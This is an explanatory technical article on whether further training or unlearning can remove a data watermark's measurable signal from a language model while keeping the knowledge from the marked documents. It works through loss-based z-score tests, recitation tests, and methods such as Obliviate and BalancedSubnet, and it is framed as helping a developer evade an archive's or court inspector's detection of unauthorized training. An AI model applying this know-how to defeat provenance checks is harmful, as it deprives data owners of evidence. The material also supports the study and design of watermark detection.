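# Removing a data watermark's signal from a trained model while keeping what the data taught

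## Marks, the responses they leave, and what suppression means

A data watermark is a signal that the owner of a text collection plants in the text so that a statistical test can later show whether someone trained a language model on it. Suppose an archive plants a watermark in a collection it controls and keeps a private record of the signal. A developer trains a model on the collection, and an inspector, who might be the archive itself or an expert working for a court, then tests the model. The developer wants the inspector to find no sign of the watermark, but also wants the model to keep what it learned from the documents. Whether further training can achieve both depends a good deal on the kind of signal and how closely the inspector looks.

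The *mark* is the planted signal. The *marked content* is the substantive text that carries the mark, including the knowledge in that text. If training on the collection left a trace, the model treats the mark differently from similar text that nobody planted. The *response* is the measurable size of that difference.

### Three kinds of mark

The simplest mark is a unique, usually random string called a *canary*. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) added one random sequence of characters to the end of every document they wanted to protect. A website could hide such a sequence in its page code, where crawlers would collect it but readers wouldn't notice it. The paper also tests a variant that replaces ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, using a random key to select which letters to change.

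A mark can also be a bias in word choice. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version, in which a random key splits the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. The software that writes the text slightly favours green words, but no single sentence looks odd. A model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the same bias, and the inspector looks for it by counting green words in the model's output.

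The third kind is an invented fact. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) made up an Argentine dessert called Heritage Pie, made with pheasant and papaya, and planted documents about it. Since the dessert does not exist, a model that connects it with Argentina has probably trained on those documents.

The best-known canary belongs to BIG-bench, a large public benchmark for language models from 2022. Each task carries the same long hexadecimal identifier. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark design, recommends such identifiers so that developers can filter out documents containing them and benchmark makers can detect who trained on the test anyway. Filtering depends on developers' cooperation and has not always worked. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses in a footnote that portions of BIG-bench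 inadvertently entered the training set, and it excludes the benchmark from its results. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, two earlier Claude models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that have reproduced the string. These reports are informal, though a model without web access has practically no chance of guessing such a string.

The reports don't establish that the models trained on test questions. Other benchmarks copied the BIG-bench string into their own canaries, and bloggers who write about AI evaluation put it in their posts, so a model may have learned it from a page with no test question on it. This is quite plausible for Google's models, because someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied under the same post that the company filters out text that includes benchmark questions, whether or not a canary is present. An archive that wants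 evidence about its own collection therefore needs a mark that stays secret and appears nowhere else.

### Measuring the response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *next-token loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 13.5% gives a loss of 2.0, and 5% gives a loss of 3.0. A string's loss is the average over its tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training text, most of all on sequences that recur many times.

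Low loss alone is weak evidence of memorization, because some text is easy to predict. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions that leak into training data, raises this objection to methods that infer memorization from low loss. Data watermarking addresses it by comparing the mark with *control strings*, which are drawn by the same random process but never planted. A model that never trained on the mark should not predict it systematically better than the controls. For a canary, the controls are other random strings of the same length. For Heritage Pie, Cui and colleagues used 1,000 statements with other details substituted, such as France or Japan as the pie's origin. For biased wording, the inspector can use other random splits of the vocabulary.

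The usual measure of the response is a z-score, which states how many standard deviations the mark lies from the average control:

z = (loss on mark − mean loss on controls) / standard deviation of controls

Cui and colleagues treat a z-score below −1.7 as significant. If the control losses follow a bell curve, a model that never saw the mark would score that low about one time in twenty. Wei and colleagues calculate their formal p-value directly from the controls, as the share with a lower loss than the mark. They also report z-scores because the mark often has a lower loss than every control they sampled, and the share then doesn't show how much lower.

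Zhang and colleagues show that drawing a mark at random lets an inspector accuse a developer fairly without knowing how the model would behave had it never seen the data. Finding that out would require retraining the model, which nobody can do for a large commercial one. In their example, a news publisher gives each article a random nine-digit identifier, and the inspector ranks all possible identifiers by the model's loss on them. At most *k* identifiers can occupy the *k* lowest places, so if the publisher's draw had no influence on the model, the chance that the real identifier landed in one of those places is at most *k* divided by the number of possible identifiers. For a false-accusation rate of 1%, the real identifier has to fall in the lowest 1%.

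Ordinary text doesn't offer this guarantee, because a model can favor a phrase without having trained on its source. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list on which "Leo Osborne" was as likely to be chosen as "Harry Potter". If a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from the training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries. A meaningless string that nobody discusses doesn't have this problem. The BIG-bench canary has it to some degree, because people do discuss it.

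Now take an example with round numbers. The control strings have a mean loss of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the model's loss on the mark is 2.0. Then

z = (2.0 − 3.0) / 0.2 = −5

which is far outside what chance would produce. Suppose the developer sets out to weaken this response, and the inspector's threshold is −1.7. The loss on the mark has to rise to 3.0 − 1.7 × 0.2 = 2.66. It need not return to 3.0. About two thirds of the gap has to close, and the remaining third can stay in the model without tripping the test.

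The loss the developer must reach depends on the threshold the inspector chooses. Someone who tests many models or many marks needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and Wei and colleagues consider a score of 4 standard deviations extreme enough for most such uses. With a threshold of −4, the developer only has to reach a loss of 2.2. A longer mark makes the developer's task harder because an average over more tokens varies less. If the string were four times as long and its tokens behaved independently, the standard deviation of the controls would fall to about 0.1. The same loss of 2.0 would then give z = −10, and the developer would have to reach 2.83 to clear the −1.7 threshold. Planting several marks also helps the owner. Ten independent marks that each scored −1.5 would clear the −1.7 threshold individually, but their combined score would be about −4.7.

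Responses of this size occur in real models. Wei and colleagues examined BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, whose training text included pages from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Those pages contain hashes, strings of random-looking hexadecimal digits, so random strings of the same length can serve as controls. One 128-character hash reached a z-score of about −10 after only 12 occurrences in the training data. Hashes of 32 characters gave strong scores only when they occurred more than 100 times. Across all the hashes, Wei and colleagues put the threshold for reliable detection at about 90 occurrences. Repetition within a single document seemed to have less effect than repetition across documents.

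In smaller models trained for the study, the response grew with the number of marked documents and levelled off at around 200 documents, since a loss cannot fall below zero. Adding more unmarked training text weakened the response in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly changed the loss on the mark in one with 410 million.

### Recitation tests and loss tests

Most people would check for a canary by asking the model to write it out. This recitation test needs only the model's ordinary output, while a loss test needs the probabilities behind that output. The two tests can give opposite results on the same model, and the arithmetic in the worked example shows why.

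If the mark is 20 tokens long and has an average loss of 2.0, the probability that the model produces the whole string in one random sample, given the right lead-in, is e⁻⁴⁰, or about four in a billion billion. An inspector will almost certainly never see it. Yet the string is still nearly 500 million times as probable as a control with an average loss of 3.0, and the loss test easily detects that difference. The average loss would have to be as low as 0.035 for the model to have an even chance of reciting the mark in one sample. At most losses between 0.035 and 2.66, the model seldom or never recites the mark but still fails the loss test. An inspector who samples many times, or who always takes the model's most probable next token, will catch some models in the lower part of this range. A developer who trains a model only until it stops reciting the mark may have raised the loss from 0.03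 to, say, 1.5, which would still give a score of −7.5.

Recitation, when it happens, is very persuasive evidence that a model has seen a test before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave base models (models not yet trained as assistants) a few solved test items and one new question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, then produced other items from the same test, in order. The method recovered 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, with their reference solutions, and one included the original's spelling mistake. None of that text was in the prompt, and chance does not explain the match.

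A model's failure to reproduce a text is harder to interpret. In the same experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base produced no complete items from OpenBookQA, a science quiz, but it may have trained on some of them without memorizing any word for word. Results also depend on the extraction protocol and on what counts as a match. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in fine-tuned models, concludes that a low extraction rate under one protocol is not enough evidence of low risk under another. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, looks first for exact copies of its canary and then for near matches, because a model may reproduce a memorized string with a character changed or a piece missing.

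The developer often decides which tests an inspector can run. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that withholds the probabilities, as Cui and colleagues point out. The inspector can still try to get the model to recite the mark or, if the mark is an invented fact, ask about it, for example which country Heritage Pie comes from. An inspector who has the weights can compute losses directly and is much harder to satisfy. A claim that a developer has removed a mark therefore means little unless we know which test the model passed.

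### What would count as success

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, usually to teach a style or a task. It uses the same method as the original training and adjusts the same weights. It can weaken the response left by a mark as a side effect. *Unlearning* is further training, or direct editing of the weights, to remove the effect of chosen training data, including such a response.

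*Suppression* means bringing the response back within the range expected of a model that never saw the mark. A loss far above the controls would also fall outside that range. *Retention* means keeping the model's performance on questions about the marked content. To remove the mark and keep the knowledge, a developer must achieve both without harming the model's general ability. Suppression alone is trivial, since the developer could ruin the model or replace it with one trained without the collection.

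All of this presupposes a comparison model, and the choice of it settles what success means. The right one here is a model trained on the same documents without the mark. For a canary, those are the documents with the string deleted. For biased wording, they are documents with the same content and no lean in the vocabulary, and for an invented fact, the collection minus the passages about the invention. Unlearning research ordinarily uses a different comparison, a model that never saw the documents at all. That suits its usual purpose, which is to honour a request to delete somebody's data. It would give the wrong verdict here, as some made-up figures show:

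| Model | z-score on the mark | Questions about the documents answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the marked documents | −5 | 80% |
| Trained on the same documents without the mark | about 0 | 80% |
| Never trained on the documents | about 0 | 30% |

Testing only for the mark cannot distinguish the two comparison models, even though they have learned different things. If a developer's removal method left a model with a z-score of 0 that answered 30% of the questions correctly, the result would be perfect by the usual standard of unlearning research. By the standard needed here, the method would have destroyed most of what the developer wanted to keep.

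Some unlearning work does use the closer comparison. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) distinguish removing whole data points from correcting one detail inside data that stays. Their examples are private details, such as a celebrity's address repeated in thousands of posts or a credit card number in a set of emails. Deleting every post or email that contains the detail would take more from the model than necessary, so they estimate how the weights would have differed if the training text had contained a harmless substitute, and shift the weights accordingly. They measure the result against an ideal, a model retrained on the corrected data. A canary that runs through hundreds of otherwise useful documents poses much the same problem. However, their formal guarantees cover only simpler models with a convex loss (one where any minimum that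 training reaches is the lowest possible). They offer only experimental results for deep neural networks, which include language models.

Retraining on the corrected data would show how any model should respond to the mark and what it should retain from the documents, but retraining is expensive, and the developer may no longer have the data. Control strings make retraining unnecessary for measuring the response, because they show how a model treats strings it never trained on, but they don't help measure retention. To measure retention, an experimenter has to write questions about the documents and ask the model before and after the removal, and preferably also ask a second model trained without the mark.

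## Removing a memorized string by fine-tuning or unlearning

A memorized string looks like the easiest mark to remove, since no fact in the documents depends on it. The early evidence comes from a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers behind today's chatbots, with only 3.3 million parameters. In 2021 Warnecke and colleagues trained it on a copy of *Alice in Wonderland* to which they had added a canary, a sentence in which Alice gives her telephone number. The number had between 5 and 20 digits, and the trained model completed the sentence with it.

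The researchers scored this memory by its *exposure*, which depends on where the planted number ranks when the model orders all numbers of that length from most to least probable:

exposure = log₂(count of possible numbers) − log₂(rank of the planted number)

This is similar to the control-string test, but it uses a rank instead of a distance from the average. The original model's exposure averaged between 43 and 109, depending on the length of the number. Ranking first among the 100,000 five-digit numbers gives an exposure of only 16.6, so the researchers presumably extrapolated these figures from a sample. Their exact size therefore means little.

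Another round of ordinary training, on a text without the number, left average exposures of 31 to 57. The results varied widely from run to run, apparently with the order of the training text, and longer training did not easily fix this. The paper's own targeted correction of the weights, using a harmless phrase in place of the number, brought the exposure below 0.001 at every length. One corrected model continued the sentence as "My telephone number is mad!", in the style of the book. Accuracy on other text after correction stayed close to that of a retrained model when the canary affected few passages and declined gradually as it affected more.

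An exposure that low is good for privacy but probably too low for suppression, which requires a response in the normal range. By the formula, more than 99.9% of other numbers would be more probable than the planted one. A number the model had never seen could fall anywhere in the ranking, with an average exposure of about 1.4. An inspector who checked both ends of the ranking might therefore notice that the model gives one number an unusually low probability. Warnecke and colleagues wanted to make extraction impossible, so they tried several replacement phrases and kept whichever gave the lowest exposure. The paper's plot for one 15-digit number shows it nearer the middle of the ranking, so the exposure may be less extreme than the table implies.

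### Whether later training wears a string away

Developers fine-tune their models for many reasons that have nothing to do with marks, and a canary might fade along the way. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, measured how quickly this happens to different kinds of material. They taught models of 7 and 8 billion parameters either 2,000 pairs of random eight-character strings or 2,000 facts that the models had not known, and continued until recall was perfect. The facts came from PopQA, which covers obscure people and things, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. After a second stage of training on something else, they tested recall again:

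| Second stage of training | Random strings | PopQA facts | TriviaQA facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts or strings (average) | 13.5% | 47.0% | 39.8% |
| Code, mathematics and chat (average) | 38.9% | 58.4% | 57.9% |
| School mathematics problems only | 24.4% | 19.0% | 9.4% |

Random strings faded more than facts on average, but after training on school mathematics (last row), the models recalled the random strings better than either set of facts.

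Chen and colleagues explain forgetting with an approximation for a single training step. A *gradient* gives the direction in the space of weights in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. One step on new material changes the loss on the old material by roughly

change in old loss ≈ −(step size) × (old gradient · new gradient)

where the dot is the usual product of two vectors. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and learning the new material also helps with the old. If they conflict, the loss on the old material rises. A developer who fine-tunes for some other purpose has no particular reason to expect a conflict with one canary, and the fading is a side effect whose size depends on what the new text happens to be.

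How well a memorized string survives later training also depends on how the model first learned it. When Chen and colleagues mixed random sequences of ordinary words into the first stage, recall of the random strings after later training on code, mathematics and chat was 77.9%, compared with 38.9% without the mixing. A canary learned in pretraining, among vast amounts of other text, may therefore last longer than strings learned in a short run devoted to nothing else. This is an inference, since the experiments began with finished models.

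Much of the apparent forgetting was also a failure of retrieval. In one comparison, replaying a tenth of the original material during the second stage raised recall from 40.1% to 83.9%. The replayed items account for at most a small part of that gain, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights still held associations the model could no longer use.

*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) trained Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to memorize one random string after another. The model forgot earlier strings as it learned new ones, but it forgot strings from later in the sequence more slowly.

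*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on twenty successive rounds of new facts, then measured the probability it assigned to the original wording of facts it could no longer state correctly. That wording kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact. For facts on which the model failed every strict question, about two thirds of the wrong answers contained content from a fact learned later, which suggests that newer material was crowding out the older.

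These were facts, not random strings, so the percentage won't carry over exactly. But in the earlier example, training lowered the loss on a canary from 3.0 to 2.0. If the model kept 69% of that gain, the loss would be 2.31 and the z-score about −3.5. The model would not recite the canary, but it would still fail the inspector's test at a threshold of −1.7.

### Cutting out the weights behind a string

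Deliberately removing a memorized string works better than waiting for the model to forget it. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods. Three used regularization, which adjusts the original training to discourage memorization, three used fine-tuning, and eleven used unlearning, five of them new. Most of the comparison used small models trained for the purpose, some on number sequences in which a fixed arithmetic rule determines each number from the last, and others on Wikipedia text. The researchers altered a small share of the training sequences at random, so that a model could reproduce them only by memorizing them. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given the beginning, produced the whole altered remainder when it always took the most probable next token.

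Their preferred method, BalancedSubnet, looks for and removes weights that matter for reproducing the memorized sequences but not for predicting other text. They also applied it to Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using real passages the models had memorized in pretraining. In the results below, *perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss on other text, so lower is better.

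| Model | Before removal | BalancedSubnet | Further training on unaltered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences | 34.7% memorized, accuracy 97.0% | 0.06%, accuracy 96.1% | 0%, accuracy 97.0% |
| Wikipedia text | 13.1% memorized, perplexity 56.9 | 0%, perplexity 57.2 | 0%, perplexity 51.7 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 53.5% memorized, perplexity 22.0 | 9.1%, perplexity 23.0 | not tested |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 89.3% memorized, perplexity 19.5 | 6.5%, perplexity 22.7 | not tested |

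Sakarvadia and colleagues rank BalancedSubnet first for offering the best balance between removal, preserved performance and speed. The ranking depends heavily on speed. In the small models, further training on unaltered text removed the memorized noise just as completely and left the model slightly better at its task, but it took about an hour on the Wikipedia model, compared with a minute and a half for BalancedSubnet. An hour might be acceptable to a developer with a single collection to clean.

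Regularization did worst. One version worked on the number sequences, but none stopped the Wikipedia models from memorizing while letting them learn normally.

In the larger models, each method removed some memorization but also did some damage. A slower, greedy method reduced memorization in the 6.9-billion-parameter model to 1.4%, lower than BalancedSubnet did, but raised perplexity to 34.6. The results also depended on the kind of material memorized. Some of the small models had learned a backdoor, a trigger phrase after which the model repeats one fixed token. In the Wikipedia model, most unlearning methods left the backdoor almost intact. BalancedSubnet removed it but raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9, a far larger increase than for random noise.

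Plain fine-tuning succeeded here, whereas Warnecke and colleagues found that it left their canary exposed. These results may not conflict, because the two studies used different models, training times and measures. Exposure reflects any tendency of the model to prefer the planted number over its alternatives. Sakarvadia and colleagues counted exact reproductions, which can fall to zero while such a preference remains.

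The number-sequence models are the closest evidence that a model can lose a memorized string without losing knowledge, because they kept the arithmetic rule after losing the altered sequences. But thousands of clean sequences had taught the same rule. In a marked archive, the documents that carry the canary may be the only source for what they report. If a removal method damaged what the model learned from those documents, its performance on other text would suffer little.

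### Obliviate

In *Obliviate*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich and Salem (2025) pursue a goal much closer to the developer's. Their method is designed to stop a model from reproducing chosen passages word for word while preserving its understanding of their content. A treated model should still be able to answer questions about who Harry Potter is, but no longer write out pages of the novels. They are motivated by copyright, where they see agreements and policies converging on limiting exact reproduction without restricting the underlying ideas.

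Obliviate fine-tunes the model on the memorized passage. At scattered positions, it makes the original word improbable and shifts that probability to the model's own next-best choices. At the other positions, it trains the model to keep its original predictions. A model that starts to recite the passage soon reaches an altered position, produces a different word and then diverges from the original text.

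Russinovich and Salem tested this on Llama-3.1 8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Qwen-2.5 7B and Yi-1.5 6B. They wrote ten synthetic articles of about 380 words, which could not have been in any model's earlier training data, and trained each model until it could reproduce them almost without fail. They also used excerpts from ten literary works, including *Moby Dick*, *Frankenstein* and the first Harry Potter novel, that the models had learned in their original training. To check for remaining memorization, they prompted the models with passages of different lengths from several points in each text, used both random sampling and always taking the most probable token, and recorded the closest match.

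Before treatment, the models reproduced more than 360 words of a synthetic article. Afterwards, the longest match was 4 or 5 words for the synthetic articles and 2 to 5 for the literary excerpts. The paper's introduction gives a looser figure of under 12 words for the synthetic articles. The paper calls its measure the longest common subsequence, which normally allows gaps between matching words. If gaps counted, any two pages of English would share more than five words in the same order, so the researchers may have counted unbroken runs or compared only short outputs, but in either case the models had stopped reciting the texts.

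The evidence that the models stayed intact is their scores on four standard benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The paper reports losses below 1% throughout, but its tables show larger drops for Qwen on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. Qwen's score fell from 70.6% to 68.5% after treatment for the synthetic articles and from 73.4% to 71.6% after treatment for the literary ones. Most other scores moved by less than a point, some upward. A loss of about two points is small, but it is less likely to be chance because it appeared in both experiments.

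Russinovich and Salem went on to ask what their method does to proofs that a model trained on a text. They used a test called *adversarial compression*. The tester searches by computer for the shortest prompt, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes the model output a target passage, and calculates

compression ratio = tokens in the target passage / tokens in the shortest prompt

If a 5-token prompt can make the model produce a 25-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 5. The prompt is too short to contain the sentence, so most of the sentence must come from the model's weights. A ratio below 1 means the tester had to supply more text than the model produced, which does not count as evidence of memorization.

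They ran the test on the first five sentences of the first Harry Potter novel. Obliviate brought the ratios below 1. As a control, they wrote reworded versions of the sentences that no model could have trained on, and the treated model's ratios on the originals closely matched its ratios on these versions. They conclude that existing ways of verifying training data may become less effective after a developer uses a method like theirs, because they typically depend on the model reproducing text verbatim.

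### From literary passages to canaries

Part of this conclusion applies to canaries. If an inspector can only read the model's output and look for the canary, Obliviate's results make it plausible that a developer could keep the canary from appearing without obvious harm to the model. Adversarial compression is a more demanding version of the same recitation test, and the treated models passed it too, at least on five sentences.

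When a model recites a memorized string, it continues from its own output, so one wrong word can keep it from reproducing the rest. In a loss test, the inspector instead feeds the model the true string and records the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it, so a mistake at one position doesn't carry over to the next. Obliviate is designed to preserve the model's predictions at most positions, so the memorized tokens there may remain as probable as before.

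The two tests can give very different results, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model has memorized a 20-token canary with a loss of 0.03 on each token, and a treatment raises the loss on four of those tokens to 7 and leaves the rest unchanged. The probability that the model recites the canary in one sample falls from more than half to less than one in a trillion. But the average loss rises only to about 1.4, which gives a z-score of nearly −8 against the control strings of the earlier example, far beyond any threshold an inspector would use.

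A real treatment could also change neighbouring positions, or push the loss at the altered ones much higher, so the example doesn't predict what Obliviate would do to a canary. Russinovich and Salem report word overlap, edit distance and compression ratios, but none of these is enough to determine that effect. Their statement about proofs of training is also broader than their evidence. They cite Zhang, Das and colleagues on such proofs, but the nine-digit identifier test in that work ranks losses and doesn't require the model to write the identifier out.

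Random strings may also respond differently from prose. In a novel, a memorized word usually has sensible alternatives, and the method moves probability to them. In a random string, no replacement makes more sense than another. The method also skips any token to which the model gives all the probability, because there is then no basis for choosing a replacement, and a thoroughly memorized random string could contain many such tokens.

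The paper assumes ordinary users who aren't trying to get at the hidden text. Russinovich and Salem acknowledge that a determined person might still extract information about a treated passage, for instance by asking a series of yes/no questions. This is a weakness for a copyright owner worried about leaks, but if the information does survive, it is welcome to a developer who wants to keep the knowledge. However, the paper's assumption doesn't cover an inspector searching for a canary.

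The paper aims to preserve the models' knowledge, but whether that knowledge survives is less certain, because none of the four benchmarks contains questions about the ten synthetic articles. Those articles would have made a good test because the models could not have learned their contents anywhere else. A model could answer most questions about *Moby Dick* from study guides and encyclopedia entries, even if the treatment had removed everything it learned from the novel itself.

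### Damage to the model and to the surrounding text

Other researchers have found string removal much more destructive. In *Get Confused Cautiously* (2024, later published at COLING 2025), Zhang, Liu and Patras tried to erase 15,000 memorized sequences of 200 tokens each from three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The simplest method, which trains the model to make the chosen text less probable, ruined all three models before completing one pass through the sequences. Some repeated a single token endlessly, and others wrote gibberish. Training on ordinary text at the same time did not prevent this.

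The paper's own method instead makes the model more uncertain about the next token and changes only a small part of the network. It avoided collapse but left much of the memorization in place. In the largest model, the share of tokens in the memorized sequences that the model predicted correctly fell from 97% to 70%, while perplexity rose from 13.8 to 19.1. With the same effort, every method removed less from larger models than from smaller ones. The paper lists as a limitation that its method greatly changes the meaning of the treated text, which a developer who wants to keep that text's content has to avoid.

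The number of sequences probably explains much of the contrast with Obliviate. Three million tokens of memorized text are hundreds of times more than ten short passages, though the models and methods differed too. A canary is a single string, so it is one of the easier cases. The claim that Obliviate is harmless rests on benchmarks of a kind that can miss serious damage to a model's writing. One of the competing methods that Zhang, Liu and Patras tested nearly quadrupled the middle-sized model's perplexity, yet accuracy on six similar reasoning benchmarks stayed within about 3%.

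A canary sits inside documents that the developer wants to keep, so removal has to affect only the canary. *Selective Forgetting* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) attempted this for private details, with a method that targets only chosen spans, such as a name or an address, and leaves the rest of the sequence out of the unlearning objective. In Llama 2 7B, correct predictions within the sensitive spans fell from 58.2% to 12.3%. But correct predictions across the whole sequences fell almost as low, from 73.2% to 13.9%, so the damage must have spread well beyond the spans. A model trained on the same documents without the sensitive details would have predicted the surrounding text as well as the original model did.

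A model that can no longer predict a string word for word may still know the facts in the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues tested general abilities and found that average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 56.9% to 53.6%, but those benchmarks did not measure knowledge of the treated sequences' contents.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested whether models keep the facts from a text when they are made less likely to reproduce it. They trained models to memorize CNN articles and book chapters, applied methods meant to prevent reproduction, and measured how much the models still reproduced and still knew. To test knowledge, they asked questions about the articles and asked for summaries of the books. They considered it acceptable for a model to repeat a fact from an article, as long as it didn't repeat the article itself.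 The four unlearning methods they tried reduced reproduction but also significantly damaged the models' knowledge of facts from the same texts.

This result weighs against assuming that a model will necessarily keep its knowledge of a text when it stops reciting it. However, three of the four methods were versions of the approach that made the GPT-Neo models collapse, and the comparison left out BalancedSubnet and Obliviate, which are more selective. The texts also carried no planted marks, so there were no control strings and no test of whether the model's response to a mark had returned to normal. A brief literature search found no study that plants a canary, removes it, and measures both the model's response to the canary and its knowledge of the documents that carried it.

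## Why a memorized string is easier to remove than knowledge

The argument that a developer could remove a canary and keep the surrounding knowledge has not been tested directly. It rests on how models store the two. A well-known fact appears in the training data in many wordings, so many different prompts can retrieve it, and the model stores it partly in weights that also serve other purposes. A random string appears in only one form, and no other ability depends on it, so removing it should do little damage to the rest of what the model learned. Experiments support several parts of this argument, but the support is weakest for facts that appear in only one archive.

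### One wording or many

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained language models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half. Because the models had been trained on every biography, a correct answer showed that they could use what they had memorized.

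When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the models learned to complete the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. With five biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6%. Larger models and more than a thousand passes through the single biographies did not eliminate this difference.

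To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts from a model's internal activations at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one wording, the classifier for the employer stayed close to chance until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sequence of birth date, city and university rather than to the person. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the classifiers could predict all six facts as soon as the person's name appeared.

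A canary resembles the single biography. The model can recall it only from the text that comes before it, so a developer who breaks that link stops the model from recalling it. By contrast, the model can recall a fact stored with a person's name when given any sentence that mentions the person.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested what this means for removal. They also used invented biographies, but showed the model some people ten times as often as others, with newly drawn wordings. They then trained the model to stop answering questions about a person's employer. In their smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. When given the beginning of a biography to complete, however, the model still did about 20 percentage points better on the people it had seen often, so it could still produce facts about them when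 prompted differently. One method, which trained the model to reply "I don't know", barely affected how well it completed the biographies.

Rare facts were also easier to remove than common ones in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. The test used real facts, such as capital cities and who wrote which book, and the common facts appeared at least 100 times as often in the training data as the rare ones.

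This helps a developer whose marked documents repeat facts found elsewhere on the web, but an archive may contain facts that appear only once, in one wording. A model may store such a fact much as it stores a canary, as the continuation of a particular text. It may even memorize the canary more strongly, because the archive put the canary in hundreds of documents.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when some people in the training data had several varied biographies, the models became better at answering questions about people who had only one. This makes the problem less worrying, because a large model trained on the varied text of the web may likewise have learned to link even a rarely mentioned fact to the name it belongs to.

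### What removal costs the surrounding knowledge

The approximation that Chen and colleagues used to explain forgetting also gives a rough price for removing a mark. Let g_m be the gradient of the loss on the mark, and g_k the gradient of the loss on the knowledge, for instance on correct answers to questions about the documents. A small change δ in the weights changes the two losses by about

change in mark's loss ≈ g_m · δ

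change in knowledge loss ≈ g_k · δ

The shortest weight change that raises the mark's loss by a chosen amount Δ points along the mark's own gradient:

δ = Δ × g_m / |g_m|²

Putting this into the expression for the knowledge, with θ as the angle between the two gradients, gives

change in knowledge loss ≈ Δ × (|g_k| / |g_m|) × cos θ

In the earlier example, the developer had to raise the loss on the canary from 2.0 to 2.66, so Δ is 0.66. Suppose the two gradients have the same length. If the cosine is 0.01, the loss on the knowledge rises by 0.0066, and a correct answer five tokens long becomes about 3% less probable. If the cosine is 0.5, the loss rises by 0.33, and the same answer becomes about 80% less probable. If the cosine were negative, removing the mark would slightly improve the answers.

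The gradient for a random canary string may have a small cosine with the gradient for the facts the developer wants to keep. A language model has billions of weights, and in a space with that many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. But gradients from the same model are related, and the canary appears in the same documents as those facts, which could make the cosine larger.

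The formula holds only for small changes, and 0.66 is not small. Both gradients change direction and length as the weights change, so the true value could be well above or below the estimate. The formula is least useful for a canary that the model has memorized almost perfectly. Its loss and gradient are then both close to zero, which makes the ratio of lengths very large. In that case the true value depends mainly on how the gradients change during removal.

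A developer also doesn't have to use the shortest weight change that removes the watermark. A change perpendicular to g_k, the gradient for a piece of knowledge, would leave that knowledge intact to a first approximation. Even if the cosine between g_k and the watermark's gradient were 0.5, this change would have to be only about 15% longer. This works well for one fact, but a collection contains thousands, each with its own gradient, and the developer can only protect the ones included in the calculation.

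Researchers can measure effects of this kind in real models. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) uses gradients to track how several unlearning methods affect removed and retained material in a 7-billion-parameter model. The calculation takes a lot of compute, so the paper concentrates on one benchmark of invented facts. No one seems to have measured the angle between a canary and the contents of its own documents.

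Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurements in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. At many points in the pretraining of the Pythia models, they split the change in a sequence's loss into the same three quantities, two lengths and a cosine. They compared memorized sequences that occurred at most five times in the training data with those that occurred more often.

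For the rarely repeated sequences, the average cosine with the updates from other training text stayed near zero, so learning from that text neither helped nor hurt them. For the often repeated sequences it was clearly negative, so other text kept pushing their loss up and each new occurrence had to bring it down again. Eichin and colleagues think this is why a model memorizes such text only if it is repeated.

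A canary planted in hundreds of documents would count as often repeated. If it behaved like the often-repeated sequences in the experiment, ordinary further training would help the developer remove it. However, the effect weakened as the models grew, and the experiment used only 32 sequences per group, mostly natural English.

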